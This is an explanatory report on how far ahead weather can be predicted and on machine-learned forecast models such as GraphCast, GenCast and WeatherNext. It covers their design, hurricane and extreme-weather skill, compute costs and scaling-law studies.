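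*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages in the growth of tiny errors. Within 6 to 12 hours, thunderstorms and other rain clouds make the cloud patterns unrelated in two runs that started almost identically. In a 2.5 km simulation, the energy of the wind differences rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Gravity waves and outflow from the cloud tops then carry the differences outward. Finally, the differences grow with the large-scale flow, doubling about once a day. Today's forecasts start with errors so large that they skip the early stages, so Selz and colleagues find that the butterfly effect hardly matters for them on average. It starts to matter as the starting errors approach a tenth of their present size.

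### What better data and better models could still gain

Craig and Selz turn these experiments into a budget. They measure range as the time until the energy of the differences reaches half its maximum, which roughly matches an anomaly correlation of 60%:

| Forecasting system | Range |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's actual system | 7 days |
| Perfect model, present starting errors | 8.5 days |
| Perfect model, starting errors cut to about a tenth | 13 days |

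On this account, forecasts could still reach about six days further ahead, with 4.5 of those days coming from better starting states and 1.5 from a better model. Craig and Selz think learned weather models have already closed much of the gap to a perfect model.

The budget also shows where the two Lorenz arguments differ. Cutting the starting error to a tenth gains 4.5 days. If errors kept growing at the same rate, a further hundredfold cut would gain another nine days. In the experiments, such a cut adds little because smaller errors grow faster.

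Other measures give different totals but a similar gap between present forecasts and the limit. Zhang and colleagues found that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth extends forecasts by three to five days. According to Hakim and colleagues, Selz's team put the limit at about 17 days on one measure, five days beyond ECMWF's present system. The team estimated that forecasts would reach it in 40 to 50 years at the recent rate of improvement. If computing power kept growing tenfold every five years, reaching the limit would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computing power.

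The limit also depends on what the forecast is for. The first three rows of the next table come from Zhang and colleagues. The figures for the tropics and for ensembles come from studies that Vonich and Hakim cite, and the midlatitude row combines both sources. The studies define skill differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| What the forecast predicts | How far ahead |
|---|---|
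| Wind patterns smaller than 200 km | less than 3 days |
| Wind patterns smaller than 400 km | less than 5 days |
| Wind patterns smaller than 1,000 km | less than 10 days |
| Large midlatitude patterns, near-perfect start | 13 to 17 days |
| Large tropical patterns, near-perfect start | more than 20 days |
| Ensemble forecasts | up to about 23 days |

Zhang and colleagues expect the rain falling at a given moment to be much less predictable than the wind. Even a perfect forecasting system would therefore predict little about a particular thunderstorm next week, though it could still give some indication of whether the week after next will be unusually warm.

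### Starting states found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim, of the University of Washington, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a learned weather model that takes little compute to run and makes it possible to trace forecast errors back to the starting values that caused them. *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) examines the extreme heat over western North America in June 2021. Ten days ahead, GraphCast predicted a trough of low pressure where a ridge of high pressure formed. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted the starting state, over up to 100 rounds, to make the forecast match what had happened. The best adjustment for the region removed over 90% of the ten-day error there, and forecasts improved out to about 23 days. The result barely changed when they left small features out of the adjustment, which suggests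 that errors in the large-scale starting state had spoiled the forecast.

Their 2026 paper repeats the search for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020. The procedure resembles 4D-Var but covers weeks instead of 12 hours:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from ERA5's analysis and compare every six-hourly step with ERA5.
2. Calculate how the total error would respond to a change in each starting value, and adjust the values to reduce it.
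3. Repeat up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and start again from the improved state.

After ten days the mean squared error was 86% lower on average, equivalent to a 63% lower RMSE, and the reduction ranged from 77% to 91% across all 732 cases. Searches with 32-bit numbers stopped helping at about 14 days, because longer forecasts need finer adjustments than those numbers can represent. With 64-bit numbers and 61 of the start times, the team extended the search to 32 days. The anomaly correlation for the height of the 500 hPa level then stayed above 60% until day 27.5 and remained distinguishable from that of the unadjusted forecasts until day 33.

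Vonich and Hakim define the limit differently from the twin experiments, as the lead time beyond which no change to the starting state reduces the error. They argue that if thunderstorm errors ended predictability after two weeks, no starting state should give a good forecast at four weeks. But they found one that did for every date they tried. Their adjustments to the starting state were about as large as the usual errors in an analysis.

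Hakim and colleagues suggest that the adjusted forecasts "shadow" the real weather. In a chaotic system, a calculation with small errors soon leaves the true path from its own starting point, but the true path from some nearby starting point may stay close to the calculation for a long time. The search may have found such starting points. That would explain why the errors of the adjusted forecasts doubled every 5.8 days, while the difference between two GraphCast runs from slightly different states doubles about every day.

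### Whether the adjusted states are real

The search used the weather it was meant to predict, which nobody can do for next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and offer their result as proof that such starting states exist, without a way to find them in advance. Even as a proof, the result depends on whether the adjustments correct real errors in ERA5 or only steer GraphCast towards a known answer. Neural networks can be steered this way, as when changing a single pixel changes an image classifier's answer.

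They give several replies. For every date, the search reached a floor that ten times more rounds did not lower. For a 32-day forecast, the starting state holds only 1.6% as many numbers as the record it has to match. The adjustments also look physical. On average they strengthen the rising air near the equator and the sinking air in the subtropics, and independent evidence from weather balloons suggests that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. Twelve searches with MERRA-2, another reanalysis, worked equally well. The adjusted forecasts also kept weather patterns of realistic strength, so smoothing does not explain the gain.

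But the physical pattern explains little of the improvement. Adding the average adjustment to ERA5's starting states reduces the error by only 1–2%, so almost all the gain comes from adjustments specific to each date. A search that fits the outcome would produce such adjustments whether or not ERA5 was wrong. The 1.6% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. Successive weather maps resemble one another, so the record holds far less independent information than its size suggests.

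A better test is to give the adjusted states to a different model. Vonich and Hakim put all 732 into Pangu-Weather, another learned model. At day 4, where the benefit was largest, Pangu-Weather's squared error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. In the heatwave study, Pangu-Weather had gained about as much as GraphCast, so that single case overstated how well the improvement carries over to another model. Vonich and Hakim argue that the comparison puts Pangu-Weather at a disadvantage, because it uses only one of the two adjusted time steps, doesn't use vertical wind or rain, and runs on a finer grid, for which they had to interpolate. But they accept that the adjustments partly correct the analysis and partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults.

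### Learned models without a butterfly effect

Another objection is that learned models may be unsuited to measuring a limit to predictability that is set by small features. In an early test, described in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started Pangu-Weather from slightly different states. The differences between the forecasts grew only slowly, with no sign of a limit.

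Their 2026 paper extends the test to six learned models and compares them with ICON. All runs started on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, and the starting conditions of the five members differed by only 0.1% of present uncertainty. Selz and Craig checked for six features of the butterfly effect. Early error growth should be fast, occur where it rains, differ from the growth pattern in ordinary ensembles, begin at small scales, come mainly from air spreading out or converging, and lead to a finite limit on predictability. ICON showed all six, even on an 80 km grid, but no learned model did so consistently.

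Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no fast growth of small errors. Each cut in the starting error, down to 0.1%, added the same extra forecast time, as in Lorenz's 1963 argument. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some fast growth, but it came from numerical noise spread evenly over the map. The noise disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when the researchers ran them on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. GraphCast appeared to have a limit of about 15 days on GPUs and 17 on ordinary processors, but noise caused this too. Selz and Craig got a limit of 12 to 13 days from ICON, a physics-based model, and conclude that such models are the more reliable guide to the limit.

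Newer learned models that produce ensembles do only a little better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them with ECMWF's ensemble, starting from the same date in June 2021. Differences between members spread to larger scales in all four, and at scales of 4,000 km and more they grew realistically. But at about 400 km, where NeuralGCM's members started out much too alike, their differences shrank for a few hours and then settled at too low a level instead of growing quickly.

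Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast features. They tested this with a standard toy system of 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but had no butterfly effect. When the same kind of network was trained on every variable at every time step, tiny errors grew fast, as they should, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its version with 24-hour steps had slow error growth and forecast usefully for 9.3 days, while the version with 1-hour steps had fast error growth and forecast usefully for 2.0 days. The 1-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, so its accumulated mistakes may account for part of the difference.

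The same researchers trained networks to run the weather backwards. One of them reconstructed past weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forward network. Models based on physical equations can't do this, because friction run in reverse amplifies every small error until the calculation blows up. Learned models evidently describe a smoother atmosphere than the real one, with the average effect of small features but without the errors they cause. This helps explain why the models forecast large patterns so well. It also means that slow error growth in GraphCast is poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere.

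Vonich and Hakim interpret the same facts differently. Their adjusted forecasts matched ERA5's record of the actual weather, not just another GraphCast run. They argue that if a model without fast small-scale error growth can follow the real weather for a month, small features may affect large ones only weakly, and the missing butterfly effect need not be a fault. This argument assumes that the adjusted forecasts follow the weather for physical reasons, an assumption Vonich and Hakim have since tested.

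### Adjusting the model instead

In November 2026 Vonich and Hakim, in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they changed the network with a correction of about 90,000 numbers, a quarter of one percent of its size. The ten-day error fell by 86%, about as much as when they adjusted the starting state. Averaged over the whole ten days, the methods compare as follows:

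| What the search could adjust, for each date | Cut in squared error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| Model only, with a separate correction for each day | 87% |

Adjusting either the starting state or the model removes most of the forecast error, but they can't both have caused nearly all of it. So a good fit after adjusting one does not show which was wrong.

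To separate the two, they used Pangu-Weather as a check. The search could change the starting state only if the change also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, and otherwise it could change only GraphCast. The adjusted starting states alone then reduced GraphCast's RMSE for the 500 hPa height by 31%, compared with 79% without the check, while the reduction for Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Most of the original improvement therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors rather than from correcting the starting state. Even the 21% may include errors that the two models share, since both were trained on ERA5, and the search still used the weather that actually occurred.

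Vonich and Hakim now write that these results make them less certain that the 30-day forecasts are evidence for a longer intrinsic limit, because they can't separate following the weather from overfitting. The twin experiments also have weaknesses, but several physics-based models agree on a limit of about two weeks for large midlatitude patterns, and that remains the better-supported figure. Skilful forecasts of daily weather well beyond day 15, made from a starting state worked out from past observations alone, would be stronger evidence against it.

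## Weather models that learn from past weather

GraphCast, the model that Vonich and Hakim adjusted, is a neural network that contains no equations of motion. Google DeepMind trained it on ERA5 to predict the weather six hours after a given state. Physics-based models improve with more computing power, but they have no direct way to learn from decades of archived weather. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) set out to use that archive.

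### One step of GraphCast

GraphCast's input is the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, so it includes how fast each value has been changing. Each state has 227 values at every point of a 28 km grid: five for the surface, such as temperature and pressure, and six for each of 37 levels above it. The grid has just over a million points, so each state contains about 236 million numbers.

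The network first moves this information onto a coarser mesh that spaces its points evenly over the globe. To build the mesh, the team took an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and split every triangle into four, six times. The resulting mesh has 40,962 nodes about 120 km apart, or one for every 25 grid points. Each node holds a list of numbers that summarizes the weather around it, and training determines what those numbers represent.

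For each link between nodes, a small neural network then computes a message from the numbers at both ends. Each node adds up the messages it receives, and another small network uses the total to update the node's numbers. GraphCast does this 16 times. If only neighbouring nodes were linked, information could travel about 1,900 km in a six-hour step, but gravity waves can cover 6,500 km in that time. So the mesh also keeps the links of all the coarser meshes the team built it from, and the longest of these span about 7,000 km.

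Finally, the network converts the result back to the 28 km grid as a predicted six-hour change and adds it to the present state to get the forecast. That forecast and the present state become the two inputs for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, compared with 1,920 for ECMWF's physics-based model, which uses 450-second steps.

To train the network, the team ran it from ERA5 states of 1979 to 2017, measured the squared error against the ERA5 states that followed, and adjusted its 36.7 million weights to reduce that error. They scored single steps at first and later runs of up to 12 steps, or three days, which also penalised errors that build up when the network works from its own output. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, Google's AI chips.

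In tests on 2018 weather, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's single forecast for 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. For the 500 hPa height, its error was 7–14% lower. Most of its losses were in the stratosphere, where errors were given the least weight in training. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and ECMWF's forecast against its own analysis. This probably helped GraphCast somewhat, because ERA5 has a coarser grid and is therefore blurrier.

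### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose the wind in a town a week from now will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal chances. A forecast of 30 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 400 the other half, which averages 200. A forecast of 20 always has a squared error of 100. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards forecasting 20, even though that wind speed will not occur. Forecasting 20 instead of 30 lowers the RMSE from 14.1 to 10 metres per second, or by 29%. The mean of an ideal ensemble also has an RMSE 29% lower than that of a single member.

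Possible outcomes differ more at longer lead times, so their average gets smoother. Lam and colleagues found that scoring GraphCast on longer forecasts during training lowered its errors at long lead times but also made its forecasts at those times blurrier.

Blurring explains little of GraphCast's lead. It can lower a forecast's error because a physics-based model makes a large error whenever it puts a sharp storm in the wrong place. But when the team smoothed both models' forecasts by the amount that gave each its lowest RMSE, GraphCast still did better on 88% of the combinations.

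The effective resolution of a model is the size of the smallest features it reproduces at realistic strength, and GraphCast's is coarser than its 28 km grid. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared GraphCast's forecasts for the day Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan in October 2019 with ERA5. The humidity map forecast one day ahead had too little variation at short wavelengths, and the one forecast 15 days ahead had even less.

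Averaging also distorts quantities that forecasters calculate from several variables. If a wind of 20 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the west or from the east, the two average to zero and the forecast shows calm air. Price and colleagues found that this kind of effect made GraphCast's wind speeds much too low.

### Sharp forecasts from random noise

An ensemble of forecasts can show several possible outcomes without averaging them. Price and colleagues made one the conventional way, by running GraphCast 50 times from slightly different starting states. It was overconfident and beat ECMWF's ensemble on only 27% of the scores they compared, because each forecast was still blurred.

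Their own model, GenCast, uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The team added random noise to the actual change in the weather over 12 hours and trained the network to remove the noise, given the two preceding states. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 stages, which takes 39 runs of the network. The result is one plausible change in the weather, and different noise gives a different one. In the wind example, an ideal model of this kind would forecast 10 half the time and 30 the other half, but never 20. GenCast's ensemble members stayed sharp even at 15 days, when their variation at short wavelengths still closely matched ERA5's.

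In forecasts for 2019, GenCast's 50-member ensemble had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of probabilistic forecast error, than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, lead time and vertical level. In the version published in *Nature*, the figure is 97.2%, according to The Decoder. For surface weather, GenCast's largest gains were often 10–30%, at lead times of up to 3 to 5 days. ECMWF's 2023 upgrade to a finer grid brought gains of 2–6%.

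ECMWF's ensemble had an 18 km grid in 2019, so GenCast was tested against an older, weaker system than today's. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) later compared GenCast with the ensemble over all of 2023, the year the ensemble moved to a 9 km grid, and found that the earlier results held.

Price and colleagues also estimated how useful the forecasts are to someone deciding whether to prepare for a cyclone. If a cyclone would cost an unprepared town 100 times as much as preparing, the town should prepare whenever the chance of a cyclone exceeds 1%. They scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is the value of knowing only how often cyclones occur and 1 is the value of a perfect forecast. For this town, GenCast's forecasts scored 11% higher than ECMWF's one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five.

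### Training on a probability score

Diffusion is slow because each 12-hour step takes 39 runs of the network. Alet and colleagues describe a model, which Google calls WeatherNext 2, that needs one run per step. In training it makes two forecasts from the same start and scores them with a version of the CRPS, which is the average error of the two minus half the distance between them. In the wind example, if both forecasts are 20, the average error is 10 and the distance is zero, so the score is 10. If each forecast is 10 or 30 at random, the average error is still 10, but the forecasts differ by 10 on average, so the score improves to 5. Under squared error the best forecast was 20, but this score favours sharp forecasts that differ from each other.

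However, the score treats each place separately, so it does not directly reward a member for having weather in one town that fits the weather in the next. To keep each map consistent, WeatherNext 2 draws 32 random numbers for every step and uses them to alter the network in the same way across the globe. The team also trained four separate networks, each of which supplies a quarter of the members, to represent uncertainty about the model itself.

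The maps from WeatherNext 3, the successor from September 2026, still have faults. Rasp and colleagues found hexagonal patterns that follow the mesh, most clearly in rain. The model's temperature forecasts for weather stations also jump at the boundaries between six-hour steps. These faults are mostly invisible in the ensemble median, but a user who needs a single realistic storm would see them.

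According to Google, WeatherNext 2 improved on the operational version of GenCast by about 10–20%. WeatherNext 3 improved upper-air scores by roughly another 5% in tests on 2024, which equals about six hours of lead time. It came out a little over a year after the WeatherNext 2 paper, whereas a six-hour gain would have taken two and a half years at the historical pace.

ECMWF runs a learned ensemble, AIFS, every day alongside its physics-based one, and released a second version on 12 May 2026. Rasp and colleagues compared it with WeatherNext 3 in live operation from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's upper-air scores were about 10% better on average in the first forecast week. Six weeks of one summer is a small sample, and the researchers scored the two ensembles against slightly different analyses.

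Testing forecasts against thermometer readings avoids having to choose an analysis as the reference. At airport weather stations left out of its training, WeatherNext 3 had a temperature score up to 40% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at short lead times. Part of this gain comes from training on data from other stations. Forecasters have long used station data to correct physics-based models in a separate step.

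WeatherNext 3 supplies forecasts in Google Search, Maps and Gemini, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

### Hurricanes

Forecasters have usually needed a global model to predict a hurricane's track, because winds thousands of kilometres across steer the storm. They have also needed a regional model on a fine grid to predict its strength, which depends on processes near the core. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* in August, describes a single learned model that predicts both. The team trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on records of almost 5,000 storms.

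For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The team equates this to about a decade of progress.

The model's grid spacing is 28 km. Google DeepMind describes this as 100 times coarser than traditional models, which means the spacing is ten times as wide if the comparison is by area. By the cube rule, the finer grid takes about 1,000 times as much computing for the same region. Most specialists had considered fine grids the main route to better strength forecasts, and ECMWF's 2023 upgrade seemed to confirm this. Google DeepMind calls the success of the coarse model an open research question. Part of the answer is probably that the team trained the network on the storm records to predict a storm's maximum wind as a separate number, instead of calculating its strength from the winds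 on the grid.

The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). That season the model predicted the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa and its landfall in Jamaica, which helped the center warn people early. In October 2026 the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall on the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head for southeastern Louisiana.

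Results from a whole season are better evidence than results from a single storm. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through early September 2026 the model's track forecasts were more accurate than those of every other public model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. They were also more accurate than the center's official forecasts, even though the center's forecasters can use the model's output.

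Learned models in general still predict a tropical cyclone's strength less well than its track. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that these models persistently underestimate storm strength. Training on reanalysis is a likely cause, because a 31 km grid smooths out a storm's core. WeatherNext 3, which also trains on storm records, has a different weakness. Its ensemble members are too alike in storm strength and size, possibly because the larger network overfits the storm data.

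### Rare and record-breaking weather

Extreme weather is a harder test for a learned model than for a physics-based one. The equations of motion hold at temperatures nobody has recorded, but a learned model has only fitted the weather in its training data.

For events in the most extreme 2% of temperatures, Lam and colleagues found GraphCast better than ECMWF's single forecast at 5 and 10 days, but worse at 12 hours. GenCast did better than ECMWF's ensemble on much rarer heat, the kind that occurs about once in seven years. When preparing costs a twentieth of the damage it prevents, GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as the ensemble's.

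GenCast's training data covers 40 years, so its range includes once-in-seven-years temperatures but not a heatwave that breaks the record by several degrees. Good scores on rare heat are therefore weak evidence that GenCast can forecast such a heatwave. There is also little evidence on extreme rain. Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3 only up to 4 mm in six hours, a moderate amount, because heavier rain was too infrequent in their data for reliable scores.

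### What a forecast costs

The developers of learned models give these times for one forecast on one chip. The last row is Google DeepMind's (2024) description of ECMWF's ensemble.

| Forecast | Length | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 10 days | one TPU | under 1 minute |
| GenCast, one member | 15 days | one TPU | 8 minutes |
| WeatherNext 2, one member | 15 days | one TPU | just under 1 minute |
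| *WeatherMesh-3* | 14 days | one consumer graphics card | 12 seconds |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 15 days | tens of thousands of processors | hours |

Some of the difference in compute comes from the grid rather than from learning. GenCast has 28 km spacing and 13 vertical levels, while ECMWF's ensemble has 9 km spacing and 137 levels. By the cube rule, the finer grid and extra levels take about 300 times as much computation, so a physics-based model on GenCast's grid would also need far less compute. But that model would forecast worse than ECMWF's present one, whereas GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble even with a coarse grid.

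Learned models use most of their compute in training. Each of the four networks in WeatherNext 2 took 490 chip-days to train, for a total of 1,960. Running a 50-member ensemble four times a day, as ECMWF does, would take a little over three chip-hours a day. At that rate, forecasting would take almost 40 years to use as much compute as training did.

Each forecast takes little compute, which allows much larger ensembles. Google DeepMind's hurricane model produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, enough that a scenario with a 1% chance should almost always appear in at least one of them.

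### What this says about compute and algorithms

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, and that search and learning, general methods that improve with more computation, keep overtaking those programs. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition, and weather forecasting looks like another. Meteorologists spent decades refining grids and writing formulas for clouds, and a neural network with no such formulas beat their best single forecast after four weeks of training.

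The comparison fits only partly, because physics-based forecasting also improved with more computation. The learned models outperformed physics-based models with less computation per forecast, mainly because they could use the record of past weather. They also have some human knowledge built in, such as a mesh that fits the globe and random numbers that apply to the whole map.

ECMWF produced the record with its 2016 physics-based system, which made about 28,000 analyses for the 39 years in GraphCast's training data. In each analysis, the system used observations to correct its model's forecast. A network that learns how one corrected state leads to the next can therefore avoid some of that model's errors and make better forecasts.

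However, the network also learns the errors that remain in the analyses. Lam and colleagues and Price and colleagues both left rain out of their main results because they did not trust ERA5's rainfall. WeatherNext 3 also learns from rainfall estimates based on satellite radar. At short lead times, this improved its rain score over those of WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble by up to 30% when measured against American ground radar and up to 10% when measured against rain gauges.

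For the forecast step alone, the learned models are a clear case of algorithmic progress, because they give better results with far less compute. They are weaker evidence that better algorithms could have replaced the decades of growth in computing power. Nobody could have trained GraphCast in 1990, because its training data depended on later observations, a 2016 forecasting model and the computers to process both.

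Most learned models still need a physics-based analysis to start each forecast. Replacing it with HealDA's learned analysis loses 12 to 24 hours of lead time, more than the roughly eight hours AIFS gained over ECMWF's physics-based forecast.

Learned forecasts would still need data assimilation, which takes 40% of ECMWF's operational computing, so they could save at most the other 60%. Changes to the physics-based system also affect the learned models. When ECMWF upgraded its model in May 2026, Google included almost four months of test data from the new version in WeatherNext 3's training so that the network would suit the new analyses.

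## How learned weather models scale and where they stop

Developers can try to improve on GraphCast, a learned weather model, by building a larger network or training it for longer, both of which take more compute. Three studies from 2026 measured how much the extra compute helps. Errors fell smoothly as compute grew a thousandfold, then leveled off with further compute, probably because the largest networks had already learned most of what they could from 38 years of weather.

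### Finding the best split of a compute budget

The studies use a method that AI researchers developed for language models. Each training example pairs one state of the atmosphere with the state six hours later. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the network times the number of examples it processes, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network must process fewer examples.

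Suppose a compute budget is enough to train a network with 50 million weights on 800,000 examples. The same budget could train 200 million weights on 200,000 examples, or 800 million weights on 50,000. The smallest network may be too simple to benefit from so many examples, and the largest has barely started to learn. The middle one probably has the lowest error.

Researchers train networks of many sizes with the same compute budget, plot error against size and fit a U-shaped curve. The lowest point is at the compute-optimal size. With a larger budget, the whole curve is lower, and the optimal network is larger and trained on more examples. A line through the lowest points gives the best error for each budget. If that line follows a power law, researchers can extend it to predict the error of a large run before starting it.

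Each point on these curves normally needs its own training run, because the adjustments to the weights shrink gradually on a schedule that depends on the run's length. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, kept the adjustments at full size and shrank them to zero only in the last 5% of a run. To get a result for a larger budget, they resumed training from the point before the shrinking began. They trained each of 15 networks once and got results for 57 combinations of size and training length, in about 4,000 GPU-hours. In a test on one mid-sized network, this schedule also gave lower errors than the usual one.

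### Five published models

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, used over 430,000 GPU-hours to compare five published designs, including GraphCast, ECMWF's AIFS and SFNO. SFNO represents the weather as waves around the globe, as ECMWF's spectral model does. They trained all five on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 and tested them on 2021, always forecasting six hours ahead on a 28 km grid. For each design, they varied the network's size and fitted a power law relating error to the number of training examples.

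| Model | Data exponent | Error after ten times more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 3.2 times lower |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 2.9 times lower |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 2.7 times lower |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 2.3 times lower |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 2.2 times lower |

The error here is a mean squared error, so Aurora's RMSE falls by a factor of only 1.8. GraphCast's error fell faster at first and was the lowest after 30 terabytes of training examples, but Aurora's was lower after 100 terabytes.

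At a fixed compute budget, processing more examples usually reduced the error more than adding weights did. For GraphCast and AIFS, the error was still falling at the largest number of examples tested. For Pangu-Weather, the error depended almost entirely on the number of examples.

"Data" in these results means the number of examples a network has processed, counting repeats. The experiments only show that training for longer is better than building a larger network, although the lay summary of *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* advises developers with a limited budget to use "more historical weather data", which could be read as advice to collect more years. Yu's team used four states a day, which gives about 61,000 examples in the whole record. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the team stopped at 10^18 FLOP, before completing a pass through the record. The exponents therefore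 describe how much networks gain from examples they have not processed before.

### Where the curve flattened

Subramanian and colleagues went much further with a single, deliberately plain design, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with almost nothing in it specific to weather. It divides the map into patches of four by four grid points, and each patch exchanges information with the patches around it. The networks had between 0.7 million and 457 million weights. The team used hourly ERA5 data, which has about 350,000 states for 1979 to 2022. They trained on the roughly 333,000 states up to 2016 and tested on later years.

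For budgets from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP, the results fitted power laws closely:

best network size ∝ C^0.584

best number of examples ∝ C^0.431

lowest error ∝ C^(−0.217)

With ten times as much compute, the best network is 3.8 times larger, processes 2.7 times as many examples, and has a 39% lower squared error, or a 22% lower RMSE. The squared error falls by about 60% for pressure and for the heights of pressure levels, but by only 35–38% for humidity. In forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis made three and five days ahead, the larger networks produced a recognisable cyclone and the smaller ones produced broken-up patterns, although some of the small networks had not trained long enough.

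The best transformer trained with 6 × 10^19 FLOP had 204 million weights. After a short final phase of training on forecasts of up to eight steps, it was about as accurate as GraphCast for most variables, but worse on temperature near the ground. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that GraphCast's training took about 10^21 FLOP, roughly 13 times as much as their transformer's. Their transformer trained for about six hours, compared with GraphCast's four weeks, on the same number of chips of a similar generation.

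Most of the difference in time comes from how well each design suits the hardware. GraphCast's message passing leaves the chip waiting for data from memory, while a transformer spends more of its time on arithmetic. On a newer chip, Yu and colleagues measured GraphCast running at 1% of peak speed and Aurora, also a transformer, at 37%. GraphCast also repeated its data far more often. It processed 9.6 million examples in its main training phase, or at least 28 passes through its 39 years of weather even if it used every hour.

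The team then used the power laws to plan two larger runs, one with 385 million weights and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the other with 1.24 billion weights and 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP. A smaller run, at 3 × 10^19 FLOP, had an error of 0.0068 on weather outside the training data, in units scaled so that all variables are comparable. Extending the curve from there gives errors of about 0.0041 and 0.0027 for the two larger runs, but both levelled off at around 0.005. The largest run used 75 times as much compute as the smaller run and reduced the error by about a quarter, instead of the predicted 60%.

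### Evidence for overfitting

By the fitted power laws, the networks run out of new weather data early. The best network goes through the whole record once at about 5 × 10^18 FLOP and about three times at 6 × 10^19. The two larger runs went through it about 6 and 14 times. The record's 333,000 hourly states also give much less variety than the number suggests, because they cover fewer than 14,000 days and consecutive hours of weather are nearly the same.

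In the two largest runs, error on the training data kept falling almost to the predicted level, while error on new weather stopped improving. In the smaller runs, the two errors had stayed close together. A growing gap between them is the usual sign of overfitting.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained the 1.24-billion-weight network with stronger protection against overfitting. They used dropout, switching off a random tenth of the network's units at each step, and pulled the weights more strongly towards zero. The gap between the two errors shrank, but the error on new weather levelled off at 0.006, slightly worse than before, and they stopped the run early. They conclude that limited data is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out that better training settings would have helped.

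Another possibility is that the error was approaching a floor that more data would not lower. A 28 km map does not exactly determine the weather six hours later, because small features missing from the map affect the outcome. ERA5 also contains errors, which no network can predict. A power law has no floor, so the real curve must eventually flatten and depart from it. A network with enough weights could still reduce its training error below the floor by memorising the unpredictable part of each example, which would produce the same gap. Training the 1.24-billion-weight network on half of the years would help tell the two explanations apart. If its error on new weather levelled off much higher, the amount of data would be the limit.

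The flattening also applies only to networks trained to minimise the squared error of a single forecast. Subramanian and colleagues note that networks trained to produce ensembles, such as GenCast and WeatherNext, may scale differently.

### Where the two studies disagree

Yu and colleagues found that wide networks, which use many numbers to describe each location, beat deep ones, which have many processing layers, in all five designs. A GraphCast with 256 numbers per location and one round of message passing did better than one with 128 numbers and 12 rounds, although both had about 1.6 million weights. The researchers suggest that weather changes almost linearly over six hours, so a network needs few layers to predict the change.

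Subramanian and colleagues found that width and depth were nearly interchangeable, with a slight advantage for depth. They trained four networks of about 150 million weights for the same number of steps:

| Width | Layers | Error on new weather |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 48 | 0.0077 |
| 768 | 22 | 0.0074 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 0.0075 |
| 1,536 | 5 | 0.0086 |

The widest network, with only five layers, did clearly worst. The two results are compatible because they cover different network sizes. Yu's team compared widths of 128 to 512, and a network that narrow may lack room to describe the weather at each location, so extra width helps more than extra layers. Once a network is wide enough, more layers become useful. Subramanian and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it separately, and their plain design may also contribute.

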